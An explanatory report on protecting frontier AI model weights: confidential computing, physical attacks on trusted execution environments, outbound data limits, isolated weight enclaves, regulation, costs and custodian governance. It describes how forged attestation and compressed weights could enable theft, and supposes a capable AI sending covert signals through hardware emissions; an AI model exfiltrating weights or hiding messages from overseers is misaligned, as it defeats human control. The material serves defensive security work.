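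Suppose an AI developer wants to run its model in a data centre that another company operates. Two design papers, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) and Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, describe similar procedures for this. In outline:

1. *Preparation.* The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the data centre, but keeps the key in a separate key service. Everyone involved inspects the program that will run the model and records its fingerprint.
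2. *Launch.* The operator starts the program inside a TEE. The program itself contains no secrets, so it doesn't matter who reads it.
3. *Attestation.* The processor and the accelerators sign a report of what they are running, much as a server does when it attests its firmware. The report includes a new public key, whose private half never leaves the protected memory.
4. *Key release.* The key service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with the approved ones. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the program's public key and sends it. The message crosses the operator's network, but the operator can't open it.
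5. *Decryption.* The program unlocks the weights inside the protected memory and passes them to the accelerators over an encrypted connection.
6. *Request.* A customer's computer checks the attestation report too, then encrypts a question so that only the program can read it.
7. *Output.* The program encrypts the answer before it leaves the protected memory. The operator can see the size and timing of the message but not its content.

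Some services decrypt customers' questions before passing them to the TEE. The operator can then read the questions, though still not the weights.

This arrangement would let a developer install its best model on a customer's own premises. Nvidia presents it as a way for a customer such as a bank or hospital to keep its data in a building it controls while the developer keeps sole control of the weights. The arrangement protects the model only while the model is running there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an unencrypted backup on another server would make that protection useless.

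### Who can still defeat it

Confidential computing depends on the chip makers, because their keys sign the attestation reports. A back door built in by a maker, or a signing key it lost, could make an unprotected machine look protected. In Nvidia's version, the key service may also send the evidence to Nvidia or Intel for verification, so the makers stay involved after selling the chips.

Who controls the key service is just as important. The cloud company's own service is convenient, but the company, or an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account, could rewrite the access rules and decrypt the weights without accessing the TEE. A developer can avoid this by running the service on its own machines, which it then has to secure. For SL4 and SL5, RAND's 2024 study of model weights recommended creating the key inside the TEE and keeping it there.

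Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is safe. A bug could leak the weights even if every fingerprint matched. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want each party to be able to read the source code and, ideally, to rebuild the program independently to check the finished version. The developer also has to remove old versions from the approved list when someone finds a flaw in them, or the key service will keep releasing the key to a program that leaks.

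Thiergart and colleagues also see gaps in the accelerators. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a TEE in the server's main processor to isolate their memory, so a failure in one company's processor can expose another company's accelerator. In the draft, they also warn that current chips can't stop someone from combining individually authorised operations to leak the weights. They advise AI companies to raise such problems while a chip is still being designed, because fixes take years to develop.

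Researchers have found flaws in trusted execution environments (TEEs). Tom's Hardware reported on one, called Fabricked, that would let a malicious cloud company read memory protected by AMD's technology and forge attestation reports.

### Physical attacks on protected memory

In September and October 2025, academic researchers announced three attacks on TEEs that required physical access to the server. Intel's TEE technologies are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

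The equipment was cheap. Battering RAM, which researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed with colleagues in Birmingham, used equipment costing under €50, according to KU Leuven. WireTap required roughly $1,000 in tools, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that they spent less than $1,000, while earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail worked on its successor, DDR5, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

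| Attack | Technology | Memory | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and altered protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Stole attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Stole Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program under AMD's protection |

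TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for AI. With a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports for machines that had no protection at all. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running jobs outside any TEE. A developer who relied on that check would have released the decryption key for its weights to a machine whose operator could read the weights. Attackers can use a stolen key to sign reports for other machines, so one badly guarded server can undermine trust in many.

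AMD and Intel both replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks. AMD announced in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for Battering RAM, and took the same position on TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel (2025) did not plan to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but it recommended a stronger protection mode, available on some newer processors, that helps against attacks like Battering RAM. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel listed three recent families of its server processors as affected. Chuang and colleagues add that Intel can't fix the weakness in existing processors with an update.

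The makers are being consistent, since Intel published this limitation in 2021. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they won't have to trust the operator, who has physical access to every machine. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Intel's remaining advice was to run the servers in secure buildings and to choose cloud companies with independent physical security, which means customers still have to trust the people in the building.

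KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff as one possible route for an attack like Battering RAM, and warns that such an attack would leave no trace. A lone technician would probably still need help. AMD describes the Battering RAM attacker as someone with both physical access and high privileges on the server's software, and an operator can make sure that no single employee has both. This separation does not protect a customer from a hostile operator, because the operator employs people with each kind of access.

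Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept attestation reports only from individual processors known to be in secure places. A key stolen from a server elsewhere would then be useless, but one stolen from a server inside an approved building would still work. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that detect tampering and erase their secrets, which would also help inside the building. Until such chips are on sale, escorts and two-person integrity remain necessary even where every job runs in a TEE.

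### Commercial promises of no operator access

Some cloud companies promise that their own staff can't reach customers' data. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, includes this promise in its service terms. It designed its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its rented servers, to prevent any operator access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that outsiders usually find such promises hard to verify, but the security company NCC Group reviewed the system's design for AWS and supported the claims in a 2023 report.

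When Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, it promised to publish the software of every production server in a public log. An iPhone sends data only to a server whose attestation matches an entry in the log, so Apple could not secretly run different software for one customer without also defeating the attestation. Apple also gave researchers tools to run the software on their own computers.

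Apple's check is better in one respect, because researchers can repeat it after each update, while a design review describes a system only as it was when the reviewers saw it. But researchers cannot tell from the published software what is in the chips. AWS and Apple also both design the security hardware they operate, whereas a developer that rents Nvidia and Intel chips from Oracle can at least hope that the chip makers would not help a dishonest operator.

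A promise that staff can't read customers' data also leaves the operator with a lot of power. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that even where staff can't log in to a customer's machines, administrative systems usually still let someone shut the machines down, duplicate them or change their security settings.

### A limit on outbound data

The weights of a leading model are far larger than the answers it produces. An operator can exploit this by limiting how fast data can leave. The time needed to copy a file is

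time = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

A model of 2 terabytes contains 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, copying it takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. At 1 megabit per second it takes about 185 days, and the thief would have to use the whole connection throughout, which would block all legitimate traffic and surely attract attention. A thief who used only 10% of the capacity to avoid notice would need about five years.

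A connection limited to 1 megabit per second could still carry nearly 100 text answers a second, if each were 600 tokens long. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, count a token as at most about 17 bits, so an answer of that length takes about 10,000 bits. They also had a model rewrite its answers more briefly and compressed the result to about 3% of the original size. A company that did this could set a lower limit or serve more people under the same one. Images and video would need much more capacity.

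An upload limit based on the full size of the weights may be too high, because thieves can compress them first. If a thief could shrink the 2 terabytes to a tenth and still have a useful model, the upload would take 18.5 days instead of 185. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still counts upload limits among the simplest and most effective defences. It also suggests limiting transfers between systems inside the data centre, which would make it harder to gather the weights on a server with an outside connection.

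Anthropic already limits outbound data to protect its weights, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). The paper recommends also requiring every outgoing message to match an incoming request. This would prevent malicious code on a server from sending out weights unprompted, though an accomplice could still pose as a customer and send requests.

The limit has to cover every connection, including the management network and any link that a chiller's manufacturer uses for remote support. It should also be in hardware that the server administrators can't reconfigure, or a thief with an administrator's login could turn it off.

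Even a perfect limit leaves other routes open:

- *Removed drives.* A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and carrying it out uses no bandwidth. Disk encryption helps here, provided that the thief doesn't also have the key.
- *Small secrets.* A 2048-bit signing key would take about two thousandths of a second to leave at 1 megabit per second. A ten-page description of a training technique would take well under a second.
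- *Sabotage.* A command to delete files or stop the pumps travels inwards, and nothing large has to leave.

### Isolated enclaves for weights

The SL5 draft bases its whole site plan on limiting what operators can reach. It puts every system that needs direct access to the most sensitive weights, including those for training, running and studying the models, in a "Weight Enclave", a physically isolated network with only the software it needs. Researchers work on a larger protected network outside the enclave and send in approved code and requests, while hardware at the boundary limits what comes out.

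Each enclave must fit in one facility and may not connect to other enclaves over a network. If data exceeds the outbound limit, staff must carry it on encrypted drives. The servers stand in shielded racks that reduce the power of stray radio signals to about a ten-billionth, partly because a capable AI model might learn to send messages by varying its own hardware's emissions.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest staying under the limit by removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or by sending out only the totals from an experiment instead of the raw data. Removing the reasoning would shorten the answers, but people outside would lose a record that might have helped them spot a misbehaving model. A company could keep that record inside the enclave for reviewers there.

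The design's ban on interactive coding keeps engineers from trying out fixes inside an enclave. Because the whole protected network lacks outside connections, the company couldn't use it to serve the public and would have to run its commercial models elsewhere, under weaker protection.

Training one model across several sites may also become impossible, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout the run. The draft offers one speculative alternative for reinforcement learning, a type of training, in which couriers would carry updates between sites once a day. It leaves open whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough instead. If they can't be, a company that wants SL5 has to put enough power and chips for its largest training run in one place, which also gives a saboteur a single target.

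The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the legitimate output, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. Someone could copy out a small model of 20 gigabytes in under two days at 1 megabit per second, so a company with a valuable small model would need other defences.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a stricter design for a facility that would only run finished models, a task known as inference. The facility is intended to meet SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts joined by *data diodes*, links that can carry data in only one direction because the equipment has no return path. It leaves out every feature that inference doesn't require. Engineers would use *formal methods* on the most important parts, proving mathematically that each one does what its specification requires.

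A one-way link into the facility can deliver questions without giving anyone a way to take weights out. But answers have to leave too, and a one-way link outwards would carry stolen weights as easily as answers. An attacker couldn't send commands back through the outbound link, but it would still need a limit on volume or a strict check on what passes.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a related set of slides by a RAND researcher and a consultant (Comer and Young, 2026), explains some of the choices behind this approach. Comer and Young chose fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and as few people on site as possible. They argue that adding security measures to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". Fewer people and deliveries would mean fewer insiders to vet and fewer parts to inspect. But the supplier of the original software and chips would have great influence,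 because the operator would find it hard to replace either later.

Fixed software and limited connectivity rule out training and frequent model updates, and probably also AI agents that search the web or operate other companies' systems. An intelligence agency that wants a model to read its files could accept those limits more easily than a company with millions of customers. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

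Emergency response is a surprising choice because Comer and Young's version offers "delay-tolerant, intermittent" service, and people dealing with an earthquake may not be able to wait. Unless the later design is faster, it would suit planning before an emergency better than decisions during one. RAND says such facilities can be built now with proven technologies, but it calls for detailed design and prototyping, so the cost and speed of a working facility are still uncertain.

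### Power, cooling and spare capacity

These designs mainly protect against reading and some kinds of tampering. Encryption can reveal changes to a file, and attestation can reveal changes to a program, but neither can restore a deleted file. Nvidia acknowledges that an operator can still disrupt confidential jobs by refusing to start them or by ending them early. A technician can also disrupt them without decrypting anything, for example by draining the cooling system.

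The main defence against outages is *redundancy*, which means having enough spare equipment, sites and copies of data to keep running when some fail. Inside a building, engineers often install one more unit than they need, such as five chillers where four would do. This covers a breakdown, but a hostile insider in the plant room may be able to stop all five, especially if they share pipes or a control system. Protecting against sabotage therefore requires spares that the same person can't reach.

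Other sites provide better protection. A service that needs the capacity of three data centres can run on four, each at 75% of its capacity, and keep running if one fails. Suppose each site has an independent 1% chance of being down on a given day. Adding the fourth site increases total capacity by a third and reduces the share of days on which the service would fall short from about 3% to about 0.06%.

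An attacker will try to make the sites fail at the same time. If one administrator's login works at all four sites, or one faulty firmware update reaches them on the same day, the fourth site adds almost no protection. The sites should have separate administrators and management networks, and preferably different contractors and equipment makers, although this makes maintenance more expensive.

The company also has to use its spare capacity, which CME chose not to do during the Aurora outage. A rule agreed in advance, such as switching after 30 minutes without cooling, would reduce the temptation to wait. The company also needs regular practice, because a backup that nobody has run at full load may fail when all the work moves to it.

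Redundancy is much harder for training. Few companies could afford to leave a second campus like Abilene idle. But companies can store checkpoints elsewhere so that a disaster doesn't destroy the whole model. If they send a copy off site every day, they lose at most about a day of training, plus the time it takes to find other computers.

The outbound limit also slows backups. A 2-terabyte checkpoint would take the same 185 days to leave as a stolen model, so a Weight Enclave has to send its backups out on encrypted drives. Each additional copy is another target for theft. If each of four sites had an independent 1% yearly risk of theft, the yearly chance of theft from at least one would be about 3.9%.

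A company can reduce that risk by encrypting the backups and keeping the key elsewhere, under shared control and with the key itself backed up. For computing that others depend on, such as an exchange, the extra copies are probably worth the risk. For a model used within one company, a few days' delay may do less harm than a theft, so fewer copies may be better.

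## What governments and AI developers require

As of December 2026, binding rules mostly require companies to manage the risks from staff and suppliers, but let them choose how. The Pentagon's rules for its cloud contractors are an exception. No law requires a private AI company to build a Weight Enclave, post two people in every server hall or countersign its firmware. Most of the detailed documents are voluntary, and the most demanding is still a draft.

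### American standards in progress

In their draft for NIST, Guo and Tomlinson call insiders a critical risk and rank firmware among the most significant threats to an AI data centre. But they leave everything outside the computing environment to a "correlative initiative", so the draft has no rules on vetting technicians or servicing chillers. Public comments closed on 25 September 2026. The final version will still be an analysis, which NIST intends as a basis for later guidelines.

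A related effort to develop a security standard for AI data centres is at an early stage. At a workshop in July 2026, Tomlinson, who works at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, presented a framework for the standard, and smaller groups discussed facilities, staff and supply chains. The agenda (NIST, 2026) also lists a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre titled "RAND SL3 Standard". Neither NIST nor RAND appears to have published the resulting text. An SL3 standard would be particularly useful because SL3 is much easier to reach than SL5 and is the lowest of RAND's levels that covers insiders.

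For now, operators have to adapt general standards. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, which consulted 21 experts, found no standard made specifically for AI data centres. It proposed writing one in phases, starting with current best practice. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, older standards fit poorly partly because they concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data centre, while a training cluster moves enormous amounts of data between its own machines, where inspection is harder.

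A voluntary NIST document can become compulsory through contracts. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that this happened to SP 800-53, the catalogue with the maintenance controls, which federal contractors now have to apply. The same could happen to the new draft. The firm also notes that the draft describes security as a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners but puts most of the work on operators. That division would be a poor basis for a contract, since an operator can't vet the employees of a tenant that holds the passwords.

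The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is a voluntary *overlay* on the same NIST catalogue, a list of what a company should add to existing controls. It aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and covers only measures that take years to prepare. A version updated on 4 June 2026 has 43 controls. Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief are among the people acknowledged in the draft, with a note that this does not mean they endorse all of it.

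Thiergart's team is also building mock SL5 data centres with AI companies, according to MATS, an AI-safety research programme. Building them may reveal more about what is practical than another round of comments would, but it may come too late. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that, on the current path, companies will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

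### Government help with vetting

The March version of the SL5 draft relied on private vetting and left open whether this was adequate. The June revision puts a government partnership first. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* describes two routes, the first of which uses government investigators and the government's rules for deciding who is trustworthy. The task force expects this route to give the strongest assurance, but it requires the government's participation and perhaps new legal powers. The private scheme, which has five sensitivity levels, is now the second route.

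The June text also requires this vetting for unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, whereas the March draft required the highest private clearance throughout the larger Red Zones. If the rest of the standard adopts the same rule, far fewer technicians will need the strictest checks.

The US government has offered some of this help. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. Companies are free to refuse. The partnerships may include help with vetting staff and with the physical and cyber security of data centres. The deadline fell in early October, but the memorandum doesn't require officials to announce which companies accepted.

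Government help with vetting could solve a legal problem. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that California, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters, lets job candidates request a copy of certain background reports that an employer buys from an investigator. A witness told the US Senate that this right can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they would have to show the evidence to a suspected agent. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation.

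The suggestion protects the government's sources, but an employee whom investigators had confused with a namesake could lose their job without learning why. A reviewer with a security clearance could see the file and hear the employee's side, which would reduce this danger. Any partnership should include such an appeal from the start, since a company is unlikely to overrule a warning from an intelligence agency.

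*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) calls for a larger national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities, but this remains only a proposal.

### What AI developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out safeguards for dangerous models. One set, the ASL-3 Security Standard, was originally meant to protect against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It first applied the standard eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4.

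The standard still covered less sophisticated insiders, presumably including a technician at a partner's data centre who could touch the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. But operators should worry most about an engineer who has the right access and skills, or one whom a foreign service has recruited. Excluding hard cases is defensible if the company says so plainly, because a promise that nobody can keep is worth little. Making the change in a footnote just before the standard took effect looks more like adjusting the standard to match the company's defences.

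Anthropic replaced much of that policy in February 2026 with version 3.0, and version 3.4 has applied since 8 July. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, version 3.0 keeps at least ASL-3 protections for models that pass its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Keeping those protections does not by itself bring the excluded insiders back into scope. For models that can automate AI research, the main concern of the SL5 work, Anthropic commits only to pursue the relevant goals in a public roadmap.

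One of these goals was to build an internal system that could find ways around Anthropic's safeguards as effectively as all the participants in its bug-bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic itself set the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had succeeded. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the new policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

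Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, recommends security at about SL2 on RAND's scale for models that could substantially help with biological weapons, and higher levels for models that speed up or automate AI research. SL2 does not cover insider threats, so a company could meet the first recommendation without being able to stop a rogue employee, though Google may well do more in practice.

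The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called in general terms for tight access controls, a secure supply chain and outside audits for the company's more dangerous models. OpenAI is also advertising for a *Senior Special Programs Security Manager* to run classified facilities and keep them ready for inspection. Government officials inspect and accredit such facilities, but this outside verification covers work for government customers, not the campuses where OpenAI trains its models.

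The companies' wider promises receive less outside verification. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external reviews of its risk reports, including rules on choosing the reviewers and on their access. A reviewer can judge a report's reasoning by reading it, but finding out whether a dismissed contractor's badge still opens a door requires a physical test. For security certificates such as ISO 27001, independent auditors check that a company has a sound system for managing its risks, but a certificate doesn't show that the company could stop an insider working for a foreign state.

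California has made some promises enforceable. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. A developer that fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. But the Act sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply by promising little. The Act may even discourage ambitious promises, since developers can be fined for breaking them.

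### Duties in the EU, Britain and Australia

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure adequately, but it does not define "adequate". Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

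The code requires developers to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. It suggests measures such as background checks on people who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights, but developers may use other measures that work equally well. Developers therefore cannot exclude all insiders, but whether they must cover sophisticated ones is open to argument.

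Data-centre companies have separate duties under NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law. Rules from 2024 require them to have a security policy for suppliers, check the backgrounds of staff in sensitive roles where necessary, and protect their buildings and utilities. These rules apply whether or not a site runs AI, and they probably matter more than the AI Act for a chiller contractor or a night guard. But national authorities enforce them, and several EU countries were late in passing the necessary laws.

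Britain made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This status brings government support during emergencies but no new legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, imposes duties on data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing capacity, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Operators must manage security risks, give a first warning of serious incidents within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. The Bill also covers larger companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and regulators may designate critical suppliers and regulate them directly. Much of the detail depends on later regulations.

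Australia has the most explicit duties on staff and suppliers. Under its critical-infrastructure rules, a covered data centre must identify its critical workers, assess whether they are suitable, and manage the risks when people leave. It must also reduce the risk that a supplier misuses privileged access. The company's board must approve an annual report to the government. Companies have to take these steps only "as far as reasonably practicable", so two companies could comply with very different levels of protection.

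They also cover only data centres that mainly serve governments or other critical infrastructure. They might not cover a campus that trains one company's own AI models, although the model weights there could be as attractive to a spy as government files.

In 2026, Australia's Department of Home Affairs updated the rules for federal agencies and tightened limits on staff posting details of their security clearances online. This is a cheap and sensible measure against foreign recruiters.

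| Rule or document | Applies to | What it asks about staff and suppliers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Code: plan for insiders; vet people who can reach unreleased weights | Act binding; code voluntary |
| EU NIS2 rules | Data-centre companies | Background checks where necessary; supplier policy | Binding through national laws |
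| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Larger data centres and some suppliers | General duty to manage risks; regulation of critical suppliers | Introduced in 2025; much depends on later regulations |
| Australian critical-infrastructure rules | Data centres that mainly serve governments or critical infrastructure | Assess critical workers; limit misuse of suppliers' access | Binding |
| California's frontier AI law | Large AI developers | Publish and follow their own plan to protect weights | Binding, with no minimum level |
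| NIST draft SP 800-239 | Any organisation that chooses to use it | Names the threats; leaves most measures to later work | Draft |
| SL5 draft | Any AI company that chooses to use it | Detailed vetting, escorts and supplier checks | Draft |

### What strict security costs

The largest drawback may be slower research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two of their five levels for protecting techniques to add little burden, and think a company could adopt the third and still be recognisable. The top two would change how people work every day. They also say a company can set different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for weights and only level 2 for techniques. This would spare most researchers the strictest rules, although a rival that learned the techniques could build a similar model without stealing the weights.

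They also report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company that stopped research for six weeks would fall about 13% behind in efficiency. Delaying a release sets a company back less, because research can continue. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic was holding back a model to strengthen its safeguards and might extend the delay. The company was worried mainly about what the model might do, not about its own staff, but its decision shows that a leading developer will sometimes delay a release for security.

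Suppose strict access rules slowed a company's research by 10%, or about 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would wipe out a 12-month lead, the rules would be worth the delay to the company only if they cut the yearly chance of theft by at least ten percentage points. A company that thinks its risk is 5% a year would refuse. But this calculation counts only the company's own losses, and a stolen model could also harm people who have no say in the decision. The best argument for binding rules is that even a well-run company will therefore tend to choose less security than everyone else would want.

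Construction costs are easier to bear. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the Abilene campus at $31.2 billion, and most of the money in such a project goes on chips, whose price doesn't depend on how secure the building is. If the building, power and cooling made up a third of the total and strict security added 20% to that third, the extra cost would be about $2.1 billion, or under 7% of the total. A delay in opening could cost more, because the chips lose value while they sit unused. No SL5 facility has been built, so these figures can't be checked against a real one.

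Approved-supplier lists raise prices and can make a site more fragile. In the SL5 draft, such lists conflict with the aim of supplier diversity when only two or three companies pass the checks. For encrypted links between sites, the draft requires two encryption devices in series from different makers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Buying from two makers is affordable for a small device but much less so for accelerators.

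Nationality rules can be the most disruptive requirements. Just Security reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the order on 30 June. A lasting ban could do more damage than many thefts, because roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the US were born or educated abroad, according to a 2023 estimate that Just Security cites.

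### Who controls the custodians

Most measures against insiders reduce the number of people with access, which gives those who remain more power. Under the SL5 draft, at least one custodian with the highest clearance must take part in every jointly approved operation on the weights. The company chooses the custodians and decides which operations need joint approval. A chief executive who could appoint loyal custodians or change the list of those operations would face few obstacles.

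A small group in control of a model could do more harm than a junior engineer whose theft might give a rival a copy, because the group could secretly train the model to serve them or keep its abilities from everyone else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that such a group might use advanced AI to seize political power. That would require much more capable models than staff would need today for ordinary fraud or sabotage, but security rules written now may still be in use when such models arrive.

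The people who use the access can also change the rules that restrict it. Loosening access would be a bad solution because it would give thieves more people to recruit. Suppose copying model weights requires approval from two of six custodians, and each has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least two are corrupt is about 0.15%. If one security chief with the same 1% risk can cancel the rule alone, the total risk rises to about 1.1%, which removes most of the protection. If cancelling the rule instead requires three of five people outside the custodian group, each with the same independent risk, that route adds only about 0.001 percentage points.

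Like the holders of a shared key, those five people must be independent in practice, so they can't all report to the chief executive. A company could give some of the votes to outside directors or to an auditor whom the chief executive can't dismiss. The software should enforce the votes so that nobody can ignore them under pressure.

Changes that loosen the rules should take effect only after a delay, say two weeks, while changes that tighten them can be immediate. Removing a custodian has to count as loosening, because otherwise someone could take control by removing custodians until only their allies were left. In an emergency, two custodians could suspend a colleague's access for a few days but could not choose the replacement.

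Ordinary staff can also act as a check if they can see the rules and report breaches safely. Anthropic (2026) publishes a policy on reporting violations of its safety framework and protecting those who report them. Such a policy is most useful when staff can also report to someone outside the company. Publishing the access rules would let outsiders notice changes, and it can be done without naming the custodians.

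Governments could hold one of the approvals too, but they have their own interests. Under the June memorandum, US agencies must make sure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a rogue custodian from switching off a military system in a crisis, but it would also stop an honest one from switching it off if officials were using it illegally. An official should therefore be one of several approvers, alongside people whom neither the government nor the company can replace at will.
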